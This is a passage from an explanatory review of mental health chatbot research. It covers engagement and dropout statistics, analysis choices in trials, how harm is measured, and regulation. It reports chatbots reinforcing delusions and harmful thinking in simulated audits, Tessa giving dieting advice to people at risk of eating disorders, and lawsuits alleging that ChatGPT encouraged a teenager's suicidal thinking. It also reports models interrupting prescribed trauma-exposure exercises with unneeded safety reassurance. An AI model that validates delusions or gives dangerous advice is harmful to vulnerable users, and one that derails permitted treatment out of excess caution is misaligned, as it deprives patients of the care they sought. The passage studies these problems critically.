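The best figures on use come from software that logs it week by week. Shoshani and colleagues report such figures for Kai. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports them for Limbic Care, a generative CBT app, which it compares with a digital workbook.

| Tool and people counted | Measure | Week 1 | Later |
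|---|---|---|---|
| Kai, students in the trial | Share still active | 100% | 83% in week 4, 72% in week 8, 61% in week 12 |
| Limbic Care, everyone given the app | Times opened that week | 2.9 | 1.0 in week 6 |
| Workbook, everyone given it | Times opened that week | 1.8 | 0.2 in week 6 |
| Clare, the 53 people still in the study at week 4 | Messages that week | 10.0 | 2.7 in week 4 |

The Clare figures cover only the most persistent users, so use among all 348 probably fell faster. Kai kept more of its users, but it sent them automatic reminders. Across studies of conversational agents, Schäfer and colleagues put average dropout at about 22%, but the range was 0% to 83%, so the average is of little use for predicting dropout from any one app.

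McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026) point out in *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* that session counts and total minutes also don't show how use is spread over time. Six long conversations in one bad weekend can add up to the same number of minutes as a short check-in every week for three months.

Some published usage times are estimates rather than measurements. Students using Kai spent an estimated 82 minutes a week on it, which matches the number of words they wrote (1,643) divided by 20. The same division gives the published minutes for the loneliest and the least lonely students. The estimate therefore seems to assume that everyone spends a minute on every 20 words, so it adds no information to the word count.

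### Counting everyone or only those who finished

An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who never opened the app. A per-protocol analysis includes only people who followed the instructions, for example by completing every session. Researchers may also analyse only completers, the people who answered the last questionnaire.

Leaving out people who gave up can bias a trial's result, even though a chatbot can't help someone who doesn't use it. Randomisation makes two groups comparable only as long as chance alone decides who is in them. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and 100 people are assigned to use it while another 100 join a waiting list. In each group, half improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9 without help and half stay the same. Everyone on the waiting list answers the last questionnaire, but in the chatbot group, half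 of the people who haven't improved decide the chatbot is useless, delete it and ignore the survey. Among those who answer, the average improvement is 4 points in the chatbot group and 3 points on the waiting list, so the chatbot appears to help.

| | Chatbot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Improved by 6 points | 50 | 50 |
| Stayed the same | 50 | 50 |
| **Average improvement, everyone assigned** | **3.0** | **3.0** |
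| Improved and answered | 50 | 50 |
| Stayed the same and answered | 25 | 50 |
| **Average improvement, completers only** | **4.0** | **3.0** |

Completers in the chatbot group score 1 point better than completers on the waiting list, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.025), even though the chatbot helped no one. A larger trial would only make this false result look more certain. The study of Ash excluded everyone who completed no follow-up questionnaire, so it was open to the same error.

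Intention-to-treat analysis has a cost of its own, because people who never used the tool dilute its effect. If the effect on users is what matters, researchers can estimate it without giving up randomisation:

effect on users = difference between the whole groups / share who used the tool.

If the full groups, including non-users, differ by 1.5 points and half of the chatbot group used the chatbot, the estimated effect on users is 3 points. This estimate is valid only if nobody in the comparison group gets the chatbot and being offered it has no effect on people who never open it. The second condition may not hold when the comparison group is on a waiting list, since people offered the chatbot may feel better just because they weren't told to wait.

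### What a model assumes about missing answers

Intention-to-treat analysis determines who is counted, but researchers still have to account for missing answers, usually with one of two methods. A mixed model estimates how each group's scores change over time, allows each person to start higher or lower than average, and uses whatever answers that person gave. Multiple imputation replaces each missing answer with several plausible ones, predicted from the person's other answers and from similar people. Researchers analyse each completed dataset and combine the results, so that differences between the datasets widen the confidence interval.

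How well either method works depends on why answers are missing:

- The student's phone breaks. This has nothing to do with their mood, and statisticians call such answers missing completely at random. Losing them makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.
- The student had a high depression score at the start, and people with high scores tend to skip surveys. If people with the same recorded answers would have similar scores whether or not they reply, the answers are "missing at random", a confusing name for something that isn't random. Both methods can correct for this, because the starting score is on record.
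- The student was improving until last week, then got much worse and couldn't face the survey. The answer is missing because of what it would have been, and nothing on record reveals this.

In their standard forms, both methods assume that the third case doesn't occur. No test can confirm this, because it would need the missing answers. Frequent surveys help, because a model can estimate the student's week-six score better with the score from week five than with only the score from before the trial.

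Researchers can at least check how much depends on the assumption. If the missing people in the chatbot group in fact did worse than the model predicted by some number of points, then

corrected benefit = estimated benefit − share missing × points worse.

If a third of the group is missing and the estimated benefit is 2 points, those people would have to do 6 points worse than predicted for the benefit to disappear, which is unlikely. If a shortfall of 1 point were enough to remove it, the result would be fragile.

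In the Kai trial, it is unclear how many answers were missing at the main measurement. The second paper's 12-week results include all 977 students, although 39% of the Kai group were no longer active by then. Either every student completed the 12-week survey, which would be remarkable, or the researchers filled in some answers, but the paper doesn't explain which. About a third of the students didn't answer the survey three months later.

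### Sessions and surveys in the ChatMind trial

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, people assigned to ChatMind completed fewer sessions than those assigned to ChatGPT, and by one measure more of them dropped out. The table gives the published percentages.

| | ChatMind | ChatGPT | Questionnaires only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all nine sessions | 39% | 62% | – |
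| Answered the final survey | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| Listed as dropouts | 66% | 47% | 44% |

The researchers recorded use differently in the two groups, so the first row doesn't clearly show that people preferred ChatGPT. They gave each ChatMind user a promotional code, which let them see how many sessions that person had started. A session counted even if the user left it straight away. People in the ChatGPT group confirmed each week that they had done their conversations. The 39% therefore comes from the app's records and the 62% from self-reports, and people tend to overstate how much of an assigned task they have done. The researchers had no record of how long anyone talked to either chatbot. They suggest that the promotional code and ChatMind's more rigid sessions may have put people off.

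The other two rows are inconsistent. If 64% of the ChatMind group answered the final survey, 36% should have dropped out, not 66%. The list of dropouts may include people who skipped sessions, but that wouldn't explain why the questionnaire group's figures don't match either, since it had no sessions. The discrepancy matters because the researchers' evidence of uneven dropout (p = 0.08) comes from the last row. By the final survey, all three groups had lost about the same share of people.

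The researchers made intention-to-treat their main analysis because of that uneven dropout, and it was a good choice in any case. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* also reports a per-protocol analysis. ChatMind did slightly better on depression when all participants were included, but ChatGPT did slightly better among those who completed the study. Both differences were tiny, so the reversal isn't evidence for either chatbot, but it shows how easily the choice of analysis could determine which one looks better when results are close.

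Even the main analysis may not include everyone who was randomised. According to the abstract, the researchers randomly assigned 185 people, of whom 147 then filled in the first questionnaire, but in the methods section randomisation comes after that questionnaire. If the abstract is right, 38 randomised people are missing from the analysis.

The people who answered the final survey were also younger than those who didn't, with the odds of answering falling by about 5% for each year of age, and they had started with a more favourable view of AI. The trial measured depression only twice, so the statistical model had little data for estimating the final scores of anyone who skipped the second survey. ChatMind's benefit over questionnaires was 2.7 PHQ-9 points, and the lower end of the interval was 0.6. People who give up on a therapy chatbot could easily have done about 1.6 points worse than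 the model assumed. With 36% of the ChatMind group missing, a difference of that size would bring the lower end of the interval to zero if the missing people in the questionnaire group had done as predicted.

### Four times the use, no extra benefit

If using these tools is what makes them work, a tool that people use more should help them more. McFadyen and colleagues tested this with 540 American adults who had at least mild symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. They randomly assigned 322 people to Limbic Care, a chatbot app, and 218 to a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises. The app delivered these through conversation and also offered open-ended chat and "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explored a problem and then picked a suitable exercise. The researchers encouraged both groups to use their materials four times a week for six weeks and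 sent everyone a weekly survey.

| | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened in six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total time | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Time in week 6 | 5.2 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Answered the week 6 survey | 83% | 83% |
| Average fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Average fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.7 | 2.7 |

People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, though 10% of the workbook group printed a copy, which the software couldn't track. But symptoms fell at about the same rate in both groups. Anxiety fell slightly more in the workbook group, but the difference was not significant, and that group had started about a point higher. Multiplying the published weekly rates by six gives intervals that exclude an advantage of 1 point or more for the app on either scale. This is much stronger evidence of "no difference"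 than the ChatMind trial provided.

The survey figures also show why non-use and dropout need separate terms. By week 6 hardly anyone was opening the workbook, but 83% of the group still answered the survey about how they felt.

In this trial, four times as many minutes of use did not necessarily mean four times as much therapy, because a minute of reading may teach more CBT than a minute of chatting. An hour over six weeks is also very little, and extra use may matter only well above that amount. The researchers excluded nine people from the workbook group who had been exposed to both tools. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept them, but nine people are too few to change the result much.

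The authors' listed employers include Limbic, the company that makes the app, and Limbic's own therapists wrote the workbook. The workbook did just as well as the app. If the app had done better, this would be a serious worry, because a company has little reason to write a good alternative to its own product.

The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show whether either tool worked. McFadyen and colleagues argue that its participants improved more than waiting groups usually do. But the waiting group in the Therabot trial improved by 4.2 points on the PHQ-9 in eight weeks, while participants in this trial improved by 2.7 points in six weeks.

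### Why heavy users seem to do better

McFadyen and colleagues then split each group at its median time spent using the tool. In both groups, the heavier users improved by about 0.9 points more than the lighter users on each scale over six weeks. The researchers took this as a sign that the materials were helping and that the improvement was not just regression to the mean.

But as with Wysa's frequent users, the same pattern could appear even if the materials did nothing, because people who were already recovering, or were more determined to get well, may have used them more. In the randomised comparison, which removes these explanations, the group with far higher use did not improve more than the other.

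Distress may also lead people to use a tool more often. In the Rosie trial, heavier users were more anxious. So neither a correlation between use and improvement nor the lack of one shows whether more use leads to more improvement.

Limbic Care's guided sessions raise the same problem. People who did more of them improved more in anxiety (p = 0.006) and in daily functioning (p = 0.007), labelled well-being in the paper. But the researchers tested four features of the app against four outcomes, and neither result meets the threshold of p < 0.0031 that a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests would require. They also compared the 94 people who had completed a guided session with 90 who had made real use of the workbook. The guided-session group improved more in daily functioning, but not in anxiety, depression or sleep. Fewer than a third of the app's users chose to complete a guided session, and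 those who did may have been unusually motivated. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomly assigning who gets the feature.

Researchers can randomise the amount of use in the same way. The Mindsurf trial extended full access for a random half of its users and found no extra benefit.

### Messages and alliance in the Kai trial

Shoshani and colleagues examined the link between use and results more closely than most. Among students given Kai, those who sent more messages had less anxiety and depression after 12 weeks, after adjusting for their starting scores. An extra 149 messages (one standard deviation) was associated with a GAD-7 score about 1.7 points lower. Lonely students wrote about twice as much as the least lonely (2,490 words a week against 1,217) and improved more. From these results, the researchers built a model in which loneliness leads to more messages,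 which lead to less anxiety. They call the model exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

Students who sent more messages also had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress (p < 0.001), even though Kai had no measurable effect on post-traumatic stress in the randomised comparison. Whatever produced that link, such as motivation or a general tendency to recover, could also have produced part of the link between messages and anxiety.

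The trial's main paper, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, makes a similar claim about therapeutic alliance, the user's sense of a bond and shared purpose with the chatbot. Students whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger used Kai more (by 0.31 standard deviations) and had fewer symptoms (by 0.58). The trial didn't randomise how close students felt to Kai and, as ReachMD notes, this analysis covered only the Kai group, so randomisation doesn't help to interpret it.

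The bond with the chatbot may have helped students recover, but a student whose anxiety lifts because exams are over may also come to feel warmly about the chatbot they were using at the time. Alliance questionnaires add to this problem because they include items on whether the work seems useful, and people who have improved will tend to agree with those. The students also rated both the bond and their own symptoms, so a tendency to answer positively could make the two ratings correlate.

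Other studies don't find a consistent link even between alliance and use. Clare users who sent more messages reported a slightly weaker alliance (correlations of −0.28 to −0.36). In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey published in 2026, people with a stronger alliance used chatbots more often but did not have longer conversations. To test whether alliance matters, researchers could randomly assign people to a warmer or cooler version of the same chatbot. A cheaper option is to measure alliance in the second week and see whether it predicts later changes in symptoms, although motivated people might still both report a stronger alliance and improve more.

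### Payments and reminders

Rewards affect use and survey completion differently, so it matters which one researchers pay for. McFadyen and colleagues paid people £9 an hour for completing surveys, with a £3 bonus for completing all six, and told them that using the app or workbook would not affect their pay. This kept most people answering the surveys without paying them to use either tool, though each weekly survey probably still reminded some of them about the app. ChatMind's researchers emailed participants twice a week and offered them access to the chatbot but no money. More than a third of the final answers were missing.

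Paying participants to use an app makes its usage logs hard to interpret. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, some participants admitted that they had used the app mainly to reach the payment threshold. The study found no link between use and improvement. The paper attributes this to the payments, which it says made participants' use too similar for a link to show. That may be right, but the study would also have found no link if use made no difference.

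Students offered Kai got course credit, automatic reminders and weekly summaries of their progress. A health service could send similar reminders but could not give course credit. If it offered Kai to patients without any reward, fewer than 61% of them would probably be active after 12 weeks, which might reduce the average benefit across everyone offered it.

### When long use is a bad sign

Companies often report how long people keep using their apps. Retention is a poor measure of success for a mental health chatbot because therapy, unlike a streaming service, is supposed to end. The student who failed an exam might stop using the chatbot in week three because they have passed the resit and are sleeping well, while a classmate might stop because they found it useless. Their usage logs would look the same. A third student might talk to it for two hours every night and see less and less of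 their friends, yet score highest of the three on any measure of engagement.

Distress doesn't seem to affect use in any simple way. Clare's more distressed and lonelier users tended to use it less, while lonely students used Kai more. Their heavy use may have meant that Kai gave them support they lacked, or that it was beginning to replace human contact. Shoshani and colleagues raise the second possibility, and Kai's exercises encourage users to notice the people they can turn to, but message counts can't distinguish between the two explanations. Schäfer and colleagues also warn against assuming that more use is better, and want studies to look for overreliance and emotional dependency.

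Researchers could make the usage logs much easier to interpret by asking a few extra questions. They could ask people who stop using the app whether they felt better, got bored or found other help. They could ask heavy users how often they had seen friends that week and how they would cope if the app went offline for a month.

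## Harm in trials and in everyday use

Most of the trials described so far measured benefit much more thoroughly than harm. A group's average score can improve while some of its members get worse, and the worst outcomes may be too rare to appear in a trial. Evidence about harm therefore also comes from test messages, case reports and lawsuits, which are harder to interpret than a randomised comparison.

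### Kinds of harm

Harm can mean a bad reply or a bad effect on the person using the chatbot. If a chatbot gives the student who failed an exam dangerous advice and the student ignores it, the reply was bad but the student is no worse off. The student may also get worse even though every reply looks reasonable, for example because chatting has replaced seeing friends.

| Harm | What might happen to the student | How researchers could detect it |
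|---|---|---|
| Wrong or dangerous advice | The chatbot recommends stopping a prescribed antidepressant | Clinicians read the conversations |
| Missed crisis | The student hints at wanting to die, and the chatbot suggests a revision timetable | Clinicians check conversations that the software did not flag |
| Reinforced delusion | The chatbot agrees that the examiners are plotting against them | Reading conversations, clinical interviews |
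| Worsening symptoms | Their PHQ-9 score rises from 9 to 16 | Counting people who get worse in each group |
| Dependence | They drop their friends and panic when the app is offline | Questions about social contact and attempts to stop |
| Delayed care | They put off seeing a counsellor until next term | Appointment records for both groups |
| Loss of privacy | An advertiser learns what they wrote | Checking where the company sends its data |

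The student may never learn about a loss of privacy, and no symptom questionnaire would detect it. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that American standards for medical data do not automatically cover chatbots, even those marketed for mental health.

### How trials look for harm

Researchers record adverse events, which are any harmful events during a study, even a broken leg, whether or not the intervention caused them. An event is serious if it leads to death, danger to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Because researchers record every event, they can compare the totals in the two groups without having to guess what caused each one.

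The number of adverse events a trial finds depends heavily on how researchers ask about them. In the trial of Limbic Care, McFadyen and colleagues asked both groups every week whether they had experienced any new adverse physical or mental health event. Over six weeks, 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points lower with the app to 7 points higher. There is therefore no sign that the app caused harm, but the trial could have missed a modest increase in adverse events.

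By contrast, Tulbure and colleagues reported no adverse events among their 19 Romanian students in a month of group therapy with a chatbot. If the researchers had asked Limbic's question every week, several students would probably have mentioned something. Many studies have no safety checks. Suhas and colleagues cite a review in which only 18% of the studies where people used a chatbot had a procedure for detecting acute risk such as self-harm, and only 16% checked the chatbot's output for harmful content.

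Most trials also exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic, who are among the most likely to come to harm. The Ash study also excluded people with severe substance problems, and McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a risk of harming themselves or others. These people can all use a chatbot once it is on sale. Most trials are also too short to detect dependence or a delusion that develops over many months.

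Data cleaning can also hide harm. In some exploratory analyses, McFadyen and colleagues left out nine people whose symptoms had changed by an extreme amount, reasoning that these changes were probably measurement errors. Some may have been, but the rule would also remove anyone the app had made much worse. The trial's main analyses included these nine people.

### What no events among 336 people can rule out

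The Kai trial assigned 336 students to the chatbot, and Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* reports that there were no serious adverse effects. To see how reassuring this is, suppose that each student has a probability p of a serious event. The chance that all n students avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no events, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

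(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Kai,

3 / 336 ≈ 0.9%.

If the true rate were 0.9%, about 9,000 of every million similar students would have a serious event within 12 weeks, yet a trial of this size would have a one in 20 chance of recording none. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial can't show that. Its evidence on the following three months is weaker because about 35% of the students did not answer the last survey. If none of the remaining 216 or so had a serious event, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1.4%.

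| Study | People given the chatbot | Duration | Events of which there were none | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulbure and colleagues | 19 | 4 weeks | Any adverse event | 15% |
| Generative Woebot | 81 | 2 weeks | Serious, or caused by the chatbot | 3.7% |
| Kai | 336 | 12 weeks | Serious | 0.9% |
| A hypothetical larger trial | 30,000 | – | Serious | 0.01% |

These limits apply only to people like those in each trial. They also don't show whether a chatbot raises the rate of events that also happen without one. If 1% of students have a crisis in a typical term, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 2%.

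### How often Therabot's staff stepped in

Staff reviewed Therabot's replies only after the chatbot had sent them. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Staff made these corrections by contacting the participant, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

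The trial offered Therabot to 106 people, so there was about one safety intervention for every seven people and one correction for every eight, although some people may have needed more than one. Participants sent roughly 27,000 messages, so if each got one reply, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. The rate per person gives a better idea of how many users might see a reply that needs correcting, although a company could truthfully advertise the rate per reply.

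At these rates, a million similar people using Therabot for as long would need about 140,000 safety interventions and 120,000 corrections. Without supervision, the chatbot would presumably make the same mistakes and nobody would correct them, so the trial doesn't show how safe Therabot would be on its own. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees it.

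Therabot may not have been at fault in the 15 safety interventions. Participants may have had suicidal thoughts beforehand, and the chatbot may have responded well. According to CrisisTalk, its developers gave it three safeguards for high-risk conversations, and it keeps talking to the user and tries to provide crisis support. But the published counts don't show how those 15 situations would have ended without staff. Dartmouth also reports that use rose at times such as the middle of the night, when someone could act on a bad reply before staff had read it.

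Other studies have needed less intervention. In the pilot *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required contacting the participant. But automated alerts catch only what the software can detect, so this study could have missed problems that Therabot's staff would have found.

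### Incidents outside trials

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) notes that new headlines about harm from chatbots appear nearly every week. Headlines show that harm can follow chatbot use, but not how often it does or whether the chatbot caused it.

One of the clearest cases is Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. In a randomised trial of about 700 women at risk, it reduced concerns about weight and shape slightly more than a waiting list did. People had written all the replies it gave in the trial. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, later offered Tessa on its website. By May 2023, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to it. That month, as the charity was about to close its human-staffed helpline, users published dieting advice that Tessa had given them, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity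 then took the chatbot offline.

Tessa almost certainly gave this advice, but nobody has established how many people followed it or became ill as a result. The earlier trial provides no estimate of either number, because the women in it used a version that could not have generated such an unscripted reply.

Lawsuits make more serious allegations. In 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court will decide in those cases whether a chatbot caused a death. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, and more families sued the company that November. OpenAI denies that it caused the boy's death. As of August 2026, no court had ruled on whether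 the allegations in such lawsuits were true, according to Diel and colleagues.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Diel and colleagues cite only the 0.15% figure and describe it as covering both suicidal thoughts and delusions.

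These figures come from software that OpenAI uses to classify conversations, so they depend on what it recognises. They don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. Any service with 800 million users will include many people in crisis, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already desperate. But the quality of its replies matters a great deal at this scale, because responding badly to even 1% of the 1.2 million would affect 12,000 people a week.

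Doctors have also published cases of people who became delusional while using chatbots heavily. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of 35 sources, covers psychiatric symptoms that appeared or worsened around the time people used chatbots. The chatbots may have reinforced the delusions. But people in a first episode of psychosis often search online for an explanation of their experiences, so the illness may also have led them to the chatbot.

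Collections of such reports are even harder to use. Futurism's *Harm Induction* describes an analysis by Frances and Ramos that linked 27 chatbots to ten types of psychiatric harm. Their report doesn't give the number of cases they found, and calculating a rate requires both that number and the number of users.

### What 119 papers on harm contain

Diel and colleagues' review (*npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) is the broadest survey of this research. It covers 119 papers, sorted by topic.

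| Topic | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and opinion only |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested chatbots' replies to invented cases |
| Relying on chatbots to think or study | 15 | Mostly correlations and interviews, with three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 looked for correlations at a single point in time, and one was an experiment |
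| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six were conceptual, and one tested replies |

The review lists 22 types of harm, all drawn from the 32 papers with no data of their own, so the list reflects experts' concerns rather than observed harm. Privacy came up most often, in 13 papers, followed by false information and bias with 12 each. The strongest evidence of a causal effect is for a non-psychiatric harm, weaker performance on mental tasks after people have handed the work to a chatbot.

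Many studies have examined dependence on chatbots, but they support few firm conclusions. In one survey, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence on a questionnaire the researchers had written themselves, and nobody has checked such scales against clinical assessments. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents, distress seems to have come before dependence, since anxiety and depression predicted later dependence but dependence did not predict either one.

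The one experiment on dependence, with 981 participants, appears to be the trial by MIT and OpenAI mentioned earlier. The kind of conversation people were assigned made no significant difference, but those who chose to use the chatbot more had worse social and emotional outcomes and more signs of dependence. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out papers on benefits and did not assess the quality of the papers they included. They warn readers not to conclude that chatbots do more harm than good.

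### Testing chatbots with suicidal or delusional messages

Researchers can test how chatbots handle dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk by writing messages from an imaginary person in crisis. Chatbots often do poorly on these tests. In one test of 29 chatbots with simulated suicidal users, none met the initial criteria for an adequate response, and about half were inadequate even by looser standards. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, ten "therapy" bots endorsed a fictional teenager's harmful ideas in 19 of 60 cases.

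A larger, more recent test let the conversations develop. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes SIM-VAIL, an automated method published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its developers ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with 30 different profiles, an average of three per pairing. The chatbots often reinforced harmful patterns of thinking, and the results were worst when the simulated users had psychosis or mania.

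Delusions are hard for chatbots to handle, partly because people rarely label them as delusions. A chatbot may respond sensibly to "I think I'm psychotic" but go along with a user who says strangers keep sending them signals. In a study that Diel and colleagues describe, chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions when the simulated user only implied them than when the user stated them openly.

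Simulated conversations have two main weaknesses. The test usually starts in an empty chat, while a real user may have months of history that changes how the chatbot replies. The test also can't show how a person would react to the reply. Someone might ignore bad advice, or take to heart a clumsy sentence that an expert would consider harmless. Suhas and colleagues cite one simulation in which 34.4% of conversations with role-play chatbots led to "psychological deterioration". The users were programs answering depression questionnaires, so the figure can help compare chatbots but doesn't mean a third of human users would get worse.

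There is much less evidence from real patients. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found 66 studies of general-purpose models, but only seven collected new data as people or clinicians used the model. Pooled results suggested that GPT-4 detected 83% of people with depression, anxiety, trauma-related problems or suicide risk. However, the prediction interval, which estimates what a new study might find, ran from 2% to 100%, so a clinic could learn almost nothing from this result about how many patients GPT-4 would miss.

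### Whether safety training gets in the way of therapy

When the material was harsher, some models did worse on the thought-challenging exercises described earlier. In April 2026, Suhas and colleagues attributed this to safety training, which teaches models to calm and protect people. They also tested the same four models on prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and the therapist helps them stay with it until it becomes less frightening.

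Four models responded to 250 moments from invented therapy sessions. In one, a patient was reliving a car crash as a therapy exercise, and the treatment called for a brief question about how distressed they felt. Two of the models told the patient they were safe in the room and should take a slow breath, which interrupts the exercise. One of these models also treated a memory of being held hostage as an emergency in progress and told the patient to follow the authorities' instructions. Three of the four models used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies.

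The examples are convincing evidence that these models can misread a therapy session. The evidence that safety training causes this is weaker, because the study didn't compare any model with a version that lacked this training. Three models did very badly at the highest level of risk, but only six of the 250 moments were at that level. Scores also differed a good deal between the language models used as judges. For whether replies were therapeutically appropriate, the average score was 0.52 from one judge and 0.90 from another.

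Suhas and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that the same models failed in both kinds of therapy. Sonnet 4.6 did best in the trauma sessions but did worse when the thought-challenging exercises were harsher. Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did badly in the riskiest trauma sessions, but the harsher exercises hardly affected them. The paper also gives Sonnet's score for appropriateness in the riskiest sessions as 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

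Some of what the study counts as interference may be good practice. The researchers made the thought-challenging exercises harsher by adding statements such as one about having thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet usually finished the exercise but often added a question about safety, which lowered its score, although most human therapists would ask too. When someone describes a trauma to a general assistant with no therapist present, calming them may be wiser than pressing on. The study's argument applies best to purpose-built chatbots that deliver a known treatment under supervision, where the software can identify the distress as part of an exercise.

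### A trial that could find harm

Before a trial starts, researchers should write down which events they will count and how they will ask about them. The list could include suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency visits, new delusions, stopping medication and cancelling an appointment with a therapist. They should ask both groups the same questions on the same days. If staff learn about crises in the chatbot group by reading messages but rely on a monthly survey for the waiting-list group, the chatbot will seem more dangerous than it is.

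Papers should also report how many people in each group got worse, for example by six points or more on the PHQ-9. In this invented example, each group has 100 people, and every score that changes rises or falls by eight points.

| | Chatbot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 45 | 25 |
| Stayed the same | 45 | 71 |
| Got worse | 10 | 4 |
| **Average improvement** | **2.8 points** | **1.7 points** |

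The chatbot group had better results on average, but more than twice as many people in it got worse. With 100 people per group, that difference is not statistically significant, because the confidence interval runs from about 1 percentage point fewer people getting worse with the chatbot to 13 points more. A trial must therefore be larger to study harm than to study average benefit, and it should use two-tailed tests.

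Therabot's published averages allow a rough estimate of how many people got worse. If changes in depression scores followed a bell curve, about 2% of the Therabot group and 8% of the waiting group would have worsened by six points or more after four weeks. That is encouraging, but only a count of actual cases would reveal whether the chatbot had badly harmed a handful of people.

Clinicians should read conversations without knowing what happened to the person afterwards. If they know someone ended up in hospital, an ordinary reply from the week before can look reckless. Researchers can mix these conversations with others from people who did well. If both groups used chatbots, researchers can also hide which chatbot wrote the replies. Two or more clinicians should independently judge whether the chatbot probably contributed to the harm.

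Clinicians who read only the conversations that software has flagged will not see the crises it missed, so they also need to read a random sample of the rest. If they read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no missed crisis, the rule of three puts the rate of missed crises among unflagged conversations below about 0.1%. A trial's paper should also state who read the alerts and how quickly. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that how developers build safety into these tools remains poorly understood.

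Very rare harms will become visible only after release, when far more people use the chatbot. A large company could give a new version to a random half of its users first. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week. If a safer version reduced this by a tenth, detecting the difference would take about a million people per group. No university could recruit that many, but they would be a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The company would still need to check that the new version had reduced distress and had not just made people less willing to mention it.

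### What regulators ask for

In the United States, a chatbot's legal status depends largely on what its maker claims. If the maker claims that it treats depression, it is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before it goes on sale. Low-risk software marketed only for general wellness is usually exempt, even if depressed people use it. An analysis cited by Suhas and colleagues found no verifiable American or European authorisation for 95% of 95,731 apps on Google's store that seemed to qualify as medical devices.

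The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency had authorised none by then. In April 2026, Suhas and colleagues wrote that it still had no explicit guidance for such chatbots. Its general rules for medical software call for evidence of clinical performance, a risk classification and monitoring after release. Woebot's founder said the app closed partly because of the cost of meeting FDA requirements and the agency's uncertainty over how to regulate language models.

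In the European Union, a mental health chatbot that counts as a medical device may have to satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management, good-quality data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. In Britain, patients and clinicians can report harm from medical devices to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. AMIA's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (June 2026) called for clarity about who is accountable and liable when something goes wrong, and for support for care that combines AI with clinicians.

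Several American states have passed laws of their own. Illinois bars companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it. California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will not include crises that the software failed to recognise.

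## What pooled trials show and why reviews disagree

Most chatbot trials are too small to show much on their own, so researchers combine them in a meta-analysis, which averages the effect across trials. For depression, the averages in recent reviews all favour chatbots but range from about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. For anxiety, they range from almost zero to more than 0.4.

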